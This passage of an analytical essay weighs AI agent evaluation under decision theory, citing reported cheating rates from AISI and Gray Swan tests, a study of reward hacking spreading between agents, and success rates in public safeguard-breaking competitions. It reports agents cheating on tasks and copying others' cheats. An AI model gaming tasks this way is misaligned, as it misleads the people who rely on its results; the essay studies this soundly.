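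The ranking also depends on the loss function. A cheating rate counts every cheat equally, but in the collection of user reports, 41 percent of incidents are rated "negligible" and 3 percent "severe". A model that rarely cheats could have the lowest cheating rate and still do the most total damage if its few cheats are severe enough.

Developers ranked in a different order on another set of test cases. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 9.1 and 7.8 percent. In Gray Swan's ranking, the top four models are all from OpenAI. But AISI tested older models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the different test cases or the different models reversed the order.

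### When frequencies respond to the design

A developer might estimate how common each problem is today and build the agent that performs best on average at those frequencies. Releasing that agent can change the frequencies.

This can happen without a hostile opponent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as having failed review. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

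If a share s of a benchmark's test cases included a cheating neighbour, the average cheating rate would therefore be about 2 + 42s percent, or 6 percent if s is a tenth and 23 percent if s is a half. After release, s depends on how often the agents themselves cheat. Suppose Vaid's two rates stay fixed and each agent sees the work of some randomly chosen others. The overall cheating rate then settles at about 3 percent if each agent sees the work of one other, and at about 38 percent if each sees the work of four, even though the developer has released the same agent in both cases.

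An opponent who studies the agent can change the frequencies much more. Suppose agent A always fails in one situation out of a thousand and never fails in the others, while agent B fails 2 percent of the time in every situation. If situations arise at random, A fails only 0.1 percent of the time. But an opponent who knows A's weakness can make it fail every time. If such opponents choose the situation in a share r of encounters, an agent's overall failure rate is

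(1 − r) × average failure rate + r × worst failure rate.

A is the better agent when r is below about 1.9 percent, and B is better above that. The formula gives Bayes risk when r is 0 and the minimax standard when r is 1. In between, it gives the worst case over a credal set, whose members put weight 1 − r on the original prior and weight r on any distribution.

By the same formula, Gray Swan's figures imply that Fable could overtake Astra only if opponents chose more than about 17 percent of the tasks, all of Astra's cheating occurred in one scenario, and Fable's was spread evenly across scenarios.

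Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. From November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against anonymous models, and 2.8 percent succeeded. Participants can adapt to each model by repeating what works and abandoning what fails, so the mixture of attacks, and in effect the prior, may depend on the model.

Attacks succeeded on 0.3 percent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have roughly even odds of breaking Nemotron within six attempts and Terra within 231. This large difference may not matter much to an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts.

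### Leaving the decision theory open to revision

Developers who can't predict these frequencies might prefer not to settle the agent's decision theory in advance. A commenter on drnickbone's post pointed out that we may later know more about which problems our agents will face. The commenter therefore recommended making sure that we and our agents can keep reasoning philosophically about decision theory, instead of letting one formal theory determine all our future decisions.

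This is good advice if the frequencies are unknown but stable. A developer who discovers that half of an agent's opponents are copies of it can change how the agent treats them. The advice helps less if an opponent picks the problem after seeing the agent, because the agent may suffer a permanent loss before anyone revises its theory. An opponent could also manipulate the revision process, for example by feeding the agent false records that make an exploitable theory look successful. Any fixed rule for revising decision theories is itself a decision procedure, so it has its own diagonal problem.

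A predictor may also trust an agent less if the agent is open to revising its decision theory. In Yudkowsky's version of Parfit's story, the driver spends $20 to rescue a traveller from the desert in return for a promised $100, and so gains on average from rescuing anyone who is more than 20 percent likely to pay. The driver will still rescue a traveller who has a 30 percent chance of adopting a theory that advises against paying, but not if the driver can see that the traveller is almost certain to adopt such a theory once home.

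The timing of revisions therefore matters. Developers can review an agent's decision theory between releases, using evidence about the problems earlier agents met, while others can still rely on how the current version will behave. An agent that can change its theory halfway through a deal can more easily correct a mistake or break its word, and a good predictor will take the second possibility into account before making the deal.
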